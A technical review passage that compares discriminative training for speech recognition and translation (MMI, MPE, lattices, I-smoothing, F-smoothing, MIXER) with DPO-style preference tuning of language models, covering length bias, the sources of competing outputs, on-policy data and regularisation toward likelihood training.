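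DPO did not collapse as PRO had, and none of the 84 models did worse than its starting model. One likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues drew all samples from the starting model before training, so mistakes during training could not produce new rejected answers. They also did not report that the worst answers were unusually long. The lesson about uninformative rejected outputs applies to both methods, but the feedback loop through accumulated lists was found only with PRO.

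Pairs with the largest gap worked best in other experiments, which used fewer samples. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) trained image generators on pairs drawn from four samples per prompt. Pairs with the largest reward gap gave faster and better training than all six possible pairs, and pairs with the smallest gap did worst. This does not contradict the results with 200 samples, because the worst of four samples is rarely extreme. A theoretical analysis, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), also finds that large and consistent gaps speed up DPO, but that they also move the policy further from the reference policy.

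Random selection has done well in DPO too. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, sampled new answers from the current policy throughout training and compared random pairs with an active method. That method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$. It did not consistently improve the win rate over random selection, and it made each training cycle about 20 times slower.

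In the least stable setting, however, random selection did more harm than active selection, the reverse of what happened with PRO. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for stronger models. PRO measured gaps with the external metric, while the active method used the policy's own scores and used the judge only afterwards. Together, the studies do not support a general rule that random pairs are safer.

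### Length bias in DPO

PRO with BLEU+1 made translations too short, whereas DPO tends to make answers too long. Whether outputs become too short or too long depends partly on the score used to rank them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of these picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose.

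The training data also set the length of the translations. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, found that systems tuned with MERT reproduced the ratio of target length to source length in their tuning set, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between tuning data and test output. In preference data, the longer answer is often the preferred one, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the DPO gradient then encourages verbosity.

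Some of the bias comes from the DPO loss itself, as *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a preferred answer of 300 tokens gains 3 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens gains 2, so the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about content. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined 1,000 pairs during DPO training and found larger losses when the preferred answer was longer, so these pairs had more influence on the update.

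Like the repairs to BLEU+1, the remedies change how the score treats length. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token. In the example above, both answers would gain 0.01 and the difference would vanish. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists length penalties and methods that give less weight to the extra part of the longer answer.

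In GRPO, dividing by output length can lengthen bad answers especially. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 training steps the average incorrect answer had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. This resembles PRO's overlong negatives, but the growth was only 5% and was measured on 100 problems.

Correcting for length can overshoot, as the length bonus did in PRO. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several methods on preferences from human annotators. DPO made answers longer than the reference policy's, by 96 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens in one with 8 billion. The length penalty in R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of this increase, but the model then favoured the shorter answer within pairs. SamPO, another length correction, made answers longer than DPO did.

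A translation has a reference length to aim for, but a chatbot's answer does not, and a longer answer is sometimes better. *BA-DPO* therefore tries to learn how much of the preference for length is bias, instead of counting every win by a longer answer as bias. In its evaluation of the larger model, the judge gave higher scores to methods with longer answers, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.1 for BA-DPO, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for SamPO, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers were worse or the judge favoured length.

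## Where the competing outputs come from

PRO failed on long sentences because its n-best lists filled up with overlong translations, even though its loss was sound. Discriminative training in general can only lower the scores of competing outputs that are included in its calculation, so the result depends on which model produced those outputs and how long ago.

Suppose a recogniser gives the correct transcript a posterior of 0.3, competitor A 0.6 and competitor B 0.1. With all three in the MMI denominator, the gradients on their log scores are +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1. If the denominator omits A, the posteriors of the correct transcript and B become 0.75 and 0.25, and their gradients become +0.25 and −0.25. Training then does not push down A, the transcript the recogniser outputs.

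### How researchers made lattices

In *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition*, Woodland and Povey recall that early work used n-best lists, which held only a small share of the probable transcripts of a long sentence. If a sentence has ten places with two plausible words each, it has 1,024 possible transcripts, and a list of 100 holds fewer than a tenth of them. A lattice can store them all with 20 arcs, because transcripts with the same word in the same place share an arc.

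Woodland and Povey made their lattices in advance:

1. Recognise every training utterance with a likelihood-trained model and a bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Keep the probable alternatives as a lattice.
2. Mark each word in the lattice with its speech sounds and their start and end times.
3. Use the same lattices in every round of MMI, recomputing the acoustic scores with the current model.

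The first step took about five hours of computing per hour of speech and was normally done only once, so the set of competitors stayed fixed during training. The weight of each competitor still changed as the model was updated.

These lattices did not always contain the correct transcript. On an 18-hour training set, the recogniser's best transcripts had a WER of 24.6%, and even the most accurate path through each lattice had a WER of 6.2%. When the correct transcript was missing, the method that Woodland and Povey built on merged it into the lattice.

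### Deliberately weak language models

A strong language model rules out most wrong transcripts by itself, which leaves the acoustic model few competitors to learn from. Speech researchers therefore often train with a weaker language model than they use for recognition, and scale down the acoustic scores for the same reason.

Woodland and Povey measured the effects of acoustic scaling and the language model separately on the 18-hour set. With one acoustic model, two rounds of MMI lowered WER from 50.6% to 49.9% with scaling but raised it to 51.3% without. With a smaller acoustic model and scaling, MMI lowered WER from 51.5% to 49.8% using a bigram language model and to 49.6% using a unigram. Scaling thus mattered much more than the choice of language model. In another experiment, scaling raised the average number of hidden states per frame with a competitor occupancy above 0.01 from 1.6 to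 8.2.

A language model can also be too weak. In *Sequence Discriminative Distributed Training of Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sak, Vinyals and colleagues trained a recurrent network on about 1,900 hours of voice search and dictation. Its WER was 10.7% after cross-entropy training. Expected-error training (sMBR) lowered it to 10.0% with a bigram language model and 10.1% with a trigram model, but raised it to 10.9% with a unigram model.

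One possible reason is that a very weak language model admits confusions that never arise in practice. Woodland and Povey raised this concern about frame discrimination, an extreme method that lets every Gaussian in the system compete in every frame. Frame discrimination had not improved on likelihood training for broadcast news. But *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* recommends unigram models for making lattices, so the best language model strength seems to vary between systems.

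### Lattices from an older model

The textbook chapter also reports an experiment by Hang Su and colleagues on 300 hours of telephone speech. They varied both the model that made the lattices and the seed model, from which sequence training started. Network 1 was trained on timings from an older Gaussian-mixture model and had a WER of 16.2%. Network 2 was a refinement of network 1, trained with cross-entropy on network 1's timings, and had a WER of 15.6%.

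| Seed model | Model that made the lattices | WER after sequence training (%) | Relative reduction from 16.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Gaussian-mixture model | 15.8 | 2% |
| Network 1 | Network 1 | 14.1 | 13% |
| Network 2 | Network 1 | 13.7 | 15% |
| Network 2 | Network 2 | 13.5 | 17% |

The first two rows use the same seed model, so the lattices alone account for the difference between 2% and 13%. The Gaussian-mixture model made different mistakes from the network, so its lattices could contain competitors that the network already scored low and omit ones that the network still scored high.

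Part of the 17% reduction comes from the better seed model. Sequence training reduced WER by 13% relative to network 2's 15.6%. In *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2013) report total reductions of 10% to 17% across their test sets, of which 4 to 7 points came from the additional cross-entropy training.

Sak and colleagues found that a weak seed model was hard to make up for. They switched from cross-entropy to sequence training at different points and continued for about three days. Switching at a WER of 15.9% led to 13.8% with MMI, and switching at 12.0% led to 10.8%. The best results, 10.5% with MMI and 10.0% with sMBR, came from waiting until cross-entropy training converged at 10.7%.

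Making new lattices during training helped much less than replacing those from the Gaussian-mixture model. In *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues gained a little by regenerating lattices after the first pass through the data and nothing by doing so again after the second. Woodland and Povey found no benefit from regenerating lattices, although one round of MMI had cut the error on their training data from 24.6% to 16.8%. These results suggest that lattices need to come from a model similar to the one being trained, but not necessarily from its latest version.

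### Runaway silence

Even large lattices include few of the network's output classes, which are the hidden states of the HMM and typically number in the thousands. One of Su and colleagues' lattices had 211,846 arcs for 7.5 seconds of speech, yet the largest practical lattices referred to only about 3% of the classes. A class outside the lattice has a competitor occupancy of zero, so MMI does not push its score down, whereas cross-entropy pushes down the score of every wrong class in every frame.

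The most damaging gap concerned silence. Recognisers have a class for pauses, which occur often in the correct transcripts but were often missing from the competitor lattices. The damage develops as follows:

1. The correct transcript has a pause between two words, so the silence class has a reference occupancy of 1 in those frames.
2. The competitor lattice has no silence there, so the competitor occupancy is 0 and the gradient is 1, before scaling. If the lattice had contained silence with a posterior of 0.95, the gradient would have been only 0.05.
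3. Training raises the output for silence and lowers the outputs for the speech sounds in the lattice. The competitor occupancy of silence stays at 0, so the next pass pushes just as hard.
4. The network uses the same weights for all frames, so it also begins to favour silence in frames that contain speech.
5. The recogniser outputs silence in place of words, and deletion errors increase with each pass.

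The objective keeps improving while this happens. Normally, the MMI objective cannot rise above zero because its denominator includes the correct transcript. If that transcript is missing, the fraction is no longer a probability and its logarithm can grow without limit.

Su and colleagues restored the missing competitor by adding an artificial silence arc alongside each word arc in the lattice. With a fairly high learning rate, the model trained without these arcs overfitted severely in the first pass, while the model trained with them improved greatly and then stayed relatively stable. Smoothing toward likelihood was another remedy.

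Veselý and colleagues used frame rejection, which drops every frame where the reference is missing from the competitor lattice. This removed only 2.5% of their training data, mostly in stretches shorter than half a second, but the large gradients from those frames had a disproportionate effect. On 110 hours of speech, MMI without rejection began to overfit after two passes according to the researchers, or three according to the textbook. With rejection, training remained stable through eight passes and reached a lower WER.

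When the reference is missing from the lattice, one remedy is to add it and the other is to drop frames. Veselý and colleagues pointed out that the reference may be missing because the recogniser's search overlooked it, because the sounds fit the model poorly, or because the transcript is wrong. They considered adding it appropriate only for search errors. The textbook chapter reports a belief that adding the reference works better than dropping frames, but gives no direct comparison.

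### Answers that never appear in preference data

Preference data is on-policy if the current version of the model in training generated the answers, and off-policy if an older version, another model or a person did. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, iterative DPO generates new pairs after each round, and online DPO generates them at every update.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) both prove that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of an answer that never occurs in the data. Kim and colleagues also show that many policies minimise the loss. These policies must match the optimal one on the answers in the data, up to a constant factor, but can assign any probabilities to other answers.

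The proofs do not account for the effect that training on one answer has on others. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single preference pair for one step, the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable. Because all answers share the model's parameters, an update can also change the probabilities of answers outside the data, with no guarantee that the change is an improvement.

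The parallel with sparse lattices follows from the algebra, since in both methods an output outside the comparison has no gradient of its own. Runaway silence has no exact counterpart in DPO, because the preferred answer is always one of the two outputs in the denominator, so the gradient on it shrinks as its lead over the rejected answer grows.

### Offline, iterative and online DPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the generating model to the latest weights. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, this starting model generated all the answers, so they were on-policy at first but became stale as training changed the model, as lattices do when they are generated only once.

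For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. For general instructions, a reward model selected the best and worst answers. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 test and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
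|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Refreshing the answers clearly helped, but refreshing them at every update helped little more than refreshing them every 10 or 100 updates. On general instructions, waiting 100 updates between refreshes made training unstable. With a different judge, GPT-4o, win rates were lower, but online DPO still led offline DPO by more than 20 points. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy in some runs, which changes the solution DPO approaches, so stale answers may not explain the whole difference.

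The speech results are similar, with large gains from replacing unsuitable competitors and small gains from refreshing them often. This is only an analogy, because a lattice holds many competitors and weight can shift among them as the model changes, while a DPO pair has a single rejected answer, which can become irrelevant once the policy stops producing anything like it.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that new answers only partly explain iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Iterative DPO also trains a separate preference model to label those answers, and this model may judge them better than the policy's own implicit reward does. They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters and preferences simulated by a reward model. Starting from the same labelled pairs, offline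 DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and iterative DPO had 72.7% after three rounds.

They then trained a preference model on the original pairs and used its estimated probabilities as soft labels for those same pairs. This raised the offline win rate to 68.0%, closing about half the gap with iterative DPO, and required no new answers.

Relying on a preference model is also risky. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, at 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third, while offline DPO reached 37.6%. A poor preference model mislabels the new answers in every round, and further rounds can make the results worse.

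### When on-policy answers help less

On-policy data did not help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either answers from a public dataset or the model's own answers, both labelled by the same preference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after one round.

| Model | Before training (%) | Off-policy answers (%) | On-policy answers (%) |
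|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Training on a model's own (on-policy) answers improved Llama about three times as much as training on off-policy answers, but improved Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. After a first round on off-policy answers, however, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr's win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after a second off-policy round. Sun and colleagues propose that models need varied answers first and high-quality ones later. The findings also fit a simpler explanation, that a weak model's own samples contain few answers worth imitating.

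Experiments by Pan and colleagues support the same conclusion. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model and used a reward model to control the quality of each answer. When the preferred answers were the best available, changing the rejected answers from the worst to the second-best tier lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the rejected answers were the worst, improving the preferred answers from low quality to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

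Pan and colleagues then replaced 10% of the data with on-policy data. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

Kim and colleagues replaced only the preferred answers, using a reward model to choose the best of several samples for each. The model trained on these answers beat one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. They then ran a second round with samples from the newly tuned model. The resulting model won 52.1% of comparisons with the first-round model and 58.6% with the model trained on the original data.

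### Why a lattice cannot cover a language model's answers

Lattices work in speech recognition because the recording limits the plausible transcripts, which mostly differ in a few words. An HMM's score for a stretch of speech also depends little on what came long before it, so many transcripts can share an arc and its score. Lattice-free MMI sums over every phone sequence that its phone language model allows. Povey and colleagues computed this sum on graphics processors.

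A language model's probability for each token depends on all the earlier ones, so two answers that differ only in their first word need separate calculations for the rest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so preference tuning has to work with a few samples, much like the n-best lists that lattices replaced.

Samples from the current policy can still represent the whole space on average. Pan and colleagues analysed a form of online DPO with fixed preferred answers and rejected answers drawn from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the logistic factor in the gradient is close to one half for every pair, and the average update direction is approximately

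$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, which leaves mainly likelihood training on the preferred answers, with a weak pull towards the reference policy. MMI similarly reduces to cross-entropy when its denominator covers every output. Consistent with this cancellation, win rates were similar for this form of DPO and likelihood training, at 37.6% and 35.8% on one dataset and 19.0% and 18.7% on another. The cancellation does not occur in ordinary online DPO, because the reward determines which samples become the rejected answers.

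Sampling from the policy finds probable competitors easily but often misses good answers that are rare. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of groups of 16 samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference optimisation remains limited by what the model produces. Discriminative training in speech avoids this problem because a human transcript supplies the correct output even when the recogniser would never have found it.

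## Keeping speech and translation models close to the likelihood solution

Speech and translation data contain a human transcript or translation for every input, so researchers can return to likelihood training at any point. In both fields, they used this to stabilize discriminative training by mixing likelihood statistics or a likelihood loss into the objective, limiting the size of each update, or both.

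Models had to be kept close to the likelihood solution to limit overfitting. Povey and Woodland found that the error rate on new speech tended to rise after a few rounds of maximum mutual information (MMI) training, so they normally stopped before that point.

### The H-criterion

The simplest remedy, which dates from 1988, is a fixed mix of the two objectives:

$$F_{H}(\lambda) = h\,F_{\mathrm{MMI}}(\lambda) + (1-h)\,F_{\mathrm{ML}}(\lambda)$$

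Only MMI has a denominator, so the mix is MMI with its denominator term multiplied by $h$. In the earlier example, "call me back" was correct with a posterior of 0.3, and its competitors had posteriors of 0.5 and 0.2. With $h = 0.7$, the gradients on the three log scores are +0.79, −0.35 and −0.14, compared with +0.70, −0.50 and −0.20 under MMI. When the correct transcript reaches a posterior of 1, the MMI gradient is zero but the mix still has a gradient of 0.3, so training continues to fit the model to the sounds of the correct transcript.

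Povey and Woodland tried several values of $h$ on 68 hours of telephone speech, training for eight rounds.

| Share of MMI, $h$ | WER, 1997 test set (%) | WER, 1998 test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood training) | 46.0 | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| 0.7 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| 0.8 | 44.1 | 44.0 |
| 0.9 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 (MMI) | 44.2 | 44.3 |

The improvement over pure MMI is at most 0.6 points. The parameters' average distance from the likelihood solution grew roughly in proportion to $h$, so the model with $h = 0.5$ had moved about half as far as the MMI model. It still achieved about three quarters of MMI's gain on one test set and slightly exceeded MMI's gain on the other. Much of the movement under pure MMI brought little benefit. A year later, Povey and Woodland reported that the H-criterion had not lowered WER with their large training sets, although it helped MMI converge without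 overtraining.

### Limiting the step with the constant D

The extended Baum-Welch algorithm, the standard way to train Gaussian-mixture models with MMI, limits each update through the constant $D$. Subtracting the old mean from the update formula given earlier shows how:

$$\hat\mu - \mu = \frac{\theta^{\mathrm{num}} - \theta^{\mathrm{den}} - (\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}})\,\mu}{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}} + D}$$

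$D$ appears only in the divisor of the step, so it changes the step's length but not its direction. Suppose a Gaussian has a mean of 1.8. The correct transcripts assign it 100 frames with an average value of 2.0, and the competitors assign it 80 frames with an average of 1.5. Without $D$, the new mean is $(200-120)/(100-80) = 4.0$, far from either average. With $D = 160$ it is 2.04, and with $D = 1{,}600$ it is 1.83.

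A single $D$ for the whole system made convergence very slow, so earlier researchers had switched to one value per speech sound. Povey and Woodland used one per Gaussian. They set it to either twice the smallest value that keeps all the Gaussian's variances positive or the competitor occupancy $\gamma^{\mathrm{den}}$ times a constant $E$ of 1 or 2, whichever was larger. In the example, $D = 160$ corresponds to $E = 2$.

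These rules were heuristic. In *Investigations on an EM-Style Optimization Algorithm for Discriminative Training of HMMs*, Heigold, Ney and Schlüter (2013) noted that extended Baum-Welch needed sophisticated step-size schemes and considerable tuning. In *Optimization-based control for the extended baum-welch algorithm*, Pylkkönen and Kurimo (2012) instead chose the smoothing constants by minimising an error measure on a small control set, which had clear benefits over the heuristics.

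Povey, Gales and colleagues, in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, interpret $D$ as a number of imaginary observations whose mean and variance match the current Gaussian. The log-likelihood of these observations under a new Gaussian equals, up to a constant, $-D$ times the KL divergence of the new Gaussian from the current one. $D$ therefore sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Pylkkönen and Kurimo (2012), in *Analysis of Extended Baum–Welch and Constrained Optimization for Discriminative Training of HMMs*, showed that extended Baum–Welch performs a constrained optimisation that links improvement in the discriminative objective to KL divergence. They concluded that its constraints on the Gaussians were a key reason for its good performance.

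### I-smoothing

The H-criterion uses the same mix for every Gaussian, whether it has ten frames of data or ten thousand. I-smoothing, which Povey and Woodland introduced together with MPE, varies the mix. It adds $\tau$ imaginary observations to each Gaussian, with the mean and variance of the frames that the correct transcripts assign to it. In MMI, the update for the mean becomes

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\theta^{\mathrm{num}} - \theta^{\mathrm{den}} + D\mu + \tau\mu^{\mathrm{ML}}}{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}} + D + \tau}, \qquad \mu^{\mathrm{ML}} = \frac{\theta^{\mathrm{num}}}{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}}$$

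As Povey and Woodland explained in a talk, this resembles the H-criterion with a share of MMI that depends on the amount of data. That share is $h = \gamma^{\mathrm{num}}/(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} + \tau)$. With $\tau = 100$, a Gaussian with 10 frames has $h = 0.09$, one with 100 frames has 0.5, and one with 10,000 has 0.99. Gaussians with little data therefore stay near their likelihood estimates, while MMI almost entirely determines those with a lot of data.

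$D$ and $\tau$ both add imaginary observations, but $D$ slows the mean's movement, while $\tau$ changes where it stops. In the example, $\mu^{\mathrm{ML}}$ is 2.0, and adding $\tau = 50$ changes the result of the first update only from 2.04 to 2.03. If the occupancies and sums stayed the same, repeated updates without $\tau$ would eventually move the mean to 4.0 for any positive $D$. With $\tau = 50$, they would stop at 2.57. In real training the occupancies change as the model improves, but $D$ and $\tau$ still have these effects.

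Povey, Gales and colleagues showed that I-smoothing is equivalent to a prior distribution over the parameters of each Gaussian. The logarithm of this prior is the log-likelihood of the $\tau$ added observations. Written as KL divergences, the two sets of imaginary observations contribute

$$-\,D\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{current}}\,\|\,\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{new}}\big)\;-\;\tau\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{ML}}\,\|\,\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{new}}\big)$$

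to the function that each update maximises. Unlike an ordinary prior, this one takes its centre from the training data themselves. GRPO has a similar pair of restraints, with clipping against the policy that generated the samples and a KL penalty against the reference policy. This is only an analogy, since the speech penalties apply to individual Gaussians and take the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

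The centre toward which smoothing pulls the parameters also affects accuracy. Povey and colleagues adapted an MPE-trained broadcast news recogniser into separate models for male and female speakers. The general model had a word error rate of 15.0%. Training on each group's data with ordinary I-smoothing lowered it to 14.8%, and using a centre that combined the group's likelihood statistics with the general model's parameters lowered it to 14.5%.

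In another experiment, they adapted recognisers from telephone conversations to voicemail with up to 28 hours of new data. When they adapted an MMI-trained model by likelihood training, it lost part of its advantage over a likelihood-trained one, especially with more data. MMI adaptation with a prior preserved the advantage and lowered WER by a relative 4.6% compared with likelihood adaptation.

### MPE with and without smoothing

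I-smoothing improved MMI only slightly, but MPE depended on it. Povey and Woodland trained models on 68 hours of telephone speech for eight rounds with different values of $\tau$. They measured error on a sample of about two hours of the training data, first with the lattices and weak unigram language model from MPE training, and then with a full search and a bigram language model, which is closer to normal recognition.

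| Training | MPE criterion (higher is better) | Training WER, unigram lattices (%) | Training WER, full search (%) | Test WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.66 | 41.8 | 26.3 | 46.6 |
| MPE, $\tau = 0$ | 0.80 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| MPE, $\tau = 25$ | 0.81 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 43.1 |
| MPE, $\tau = 50$ | 0.79 | 27.9 | 20.6 | 43.1 |
| MPE, $\tau = 100$ | 0.77 | 29.9 | 21.6 | 43.3 |

Without I-smoothing, MPE training raised the MPE criterion from 0.66 to 0.80 but worsened test WER from 46.6% to 50.7%. With $\tau = 50$, the criterion rose almost as much, to 0.79, but test WER fell to 43.1%, 7.6 points lower than without smoothing. Povey and Woodland concluded that I-smoothing works by improving generalisation, and that optimising the criterion well does not ensure good test results.

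Smoothing did not hinder optimisation in this case, since the smoothed model with $\tau = 25$ reached a slightly higher value of the MPE criterion than the unsmoothed one. Smoothing cannot raise the criterion's maximum, so the unsmoothed run had not reached that maximum after eight rounds.

On the training recordings, the unsmoothed model's error was 13.3 points lower than the likelihood model's with the unigram lattices, but only 0.8 points lower with the full search. Much of its improvement therefore depended on the competitors and language model used in training, which simple memorisation of the recordings would not explain. This problem was less severe with MMI, whose full-search error on the training sample was 18.6% without any smoothing.

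One likely reason for the difference is that occupancies are usually much smaller in MPE than in MMI. The MMI update always includes the full likelihood statistics of the correct transcript, while MPE weights each arc by how far its accuracy is above or below average, which leaves some Gaussians with very little data. Povey and Woodland therefore regarded $\tau = 50$ in MPE as at least as much smoothing as $\tau = 200$ in MMI.

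The effect of I-smoothing on MMI is harder to isolate. With 68 hours of data, I-smoothing lowered test WER from 44.3% to 43.8% and raised full-search training error from 18.6% to 19.7%, which is the usual trade-off. With 265 hours, it lowered test WER by 0.4 points, but training error also fell, from 23.2% to 22.2%. The smoothed runs also used $E = 1$ instead of 2, which allows larger steps, so smoothing may not explain the whole change.

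### F-smoothing in neural networks

Neural acoustic models have no Gaussians to which engineers could add observations. Su and colleagues carried the idea over by mixing losses, a method called frame smoothing or F-smoothing:

$$L_{\mathrm{FS}}(\theta) = (1-H)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + H\,L_{\mathrm{seq}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy for individual frames and $L_{\mathrm{seq}}$ is the sequence loss, such as negative MMI. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* recommends values of $H$ from 4/5 to 10/11, which give the sequence loss four to ten times the weight of cross-entropy.

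According to the textbook chapter, engineers recognise the problem by tracking the sequence criterion together with frame accuracy. Frame accuracy is the share of frames in which the network picks the correct state without a lattice or language model. In a run that overfits, the sequence criterion keeps improving while frame accuracy collapses.

Su and colleagues offered F-smoothing as an alternative to adding silence arcs to the lattices, since it also counteracts runaway silence. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 in a frame that contains speech, the cross-entropy gradient on the silence output is −0.6, which F-smoothing with $H = 0.8$ scales to −0.12. This restores some of the downward push that MMI lacks when the lattice has no silence in that frame.

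On 300 hours of telephone speech, F-smoothing lowered WER by 0.6 points (4% relative). It also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. According to the chapter, sparse lattices are probably not the only cause of overfitting. Sequences occupy a much larger space than single frames, so the distribution estimated from the training data is more likely to differ from that of new speech.

The chapter reports that ordinary L1 and L2 penalties, which are based on the absolute or squared size of the weights, did not help, but it gives no figures. This is plausibly because they pull the weights towards zero, where the network cannot tell sounds apart. Cross-entropy instead pulls the network's outputs towards those of a working recogniser.

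In *Annealed f-Smoothing as a Mechanism to Speed up Neural Network Training*, Sainath, Peddinti and colleagues at Google (2017) tested ways of mixing cross-entropy and sMBR during sequence training, this time to reduce the total number of training steps.

### Three regularisers in lattice-free MMI

Lattice-free MMI provides a test of the sparse-lattice explanation, because its denominator does not depend on lattices. It still overfitted. Povey and colleagues therefore added three regularisers:

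- **Cross-entropy.** A second output layer, with its own copy of the last hidden layer, learns to predict the frame labels. Engineers can discard these layers after training, so cross-entropy influences the recogniser only through the layers that both outputs share.
- **A penalty on the outputs.** The objective loses $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\lVert y\rVert^2$ for each frame, where $y$ is the vector of network outputs and $c$ is 0.0005. Adding the same number to every output in a frame leaves the MMI objective unchanged, so without this penalty nothing in the objective fixes the outputs' overall level.
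- **A leaky HMM.** In each frame, the model can jump from its current state to any other, as if it had stopped and restarted. The jumps have a weight of 0.1 and make the model gradually forget earlier context.

The table gives WER on a telephone test set for a network trained on 300 hours of speech.

| Regularisers | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8 |
| Leaky HMM | 16.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.9 |
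| Output penalty | 15.9 |
| Output penalty and leaky HMM | 15.8 |
| Cross-entropy and leaky HMM | 15.7 |
| Cross-entropy and output penalty | 15.7 |
| All three | 15.6 |

The gains from the three regularisers appear to overlap considerably, although Povey and colleagues describe them as largely additive. Used separately, the regularisers lowered WER by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 points, a total of 2.2, but using all three together lowered it by only 1.2. The output penalty worked as well as cross-entropy even though it uses no transcripts, so part of the benefit of smoothing toward likelihood may come simply from limiting extreme outputs.

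### MIXER's gradual shift to reward

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) set out to train networks that generate text word by word, using REINFORCE with the evaluation metric as the reward. Training from randomly initialised weights never converged in a reasonable time. An untrained model spreads its probability over about 10,000 words at each step, while a model trained with cross-entropy on one of their datasets spread it over about 50. For a ten-word headline, cross-entropy training therefore reduces the effective number of candidates from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$.

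Their method, MIXER, starts with cross-entropy and introduces the reward from the end of the sentence backwards:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep cross-entropy for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The model generates those words itself and learns from the reward with REINFORCE.
3. Extend the generated part by another two or three words, train for five more passes, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

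In the table, "own predictions" refers to Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes gives the model its own previous word as input during training but keeps the reference word as the target and cross-entropy as the loss. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output.

| Task | Metric | Cross-entropy | Own predictions | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline generation | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
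| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

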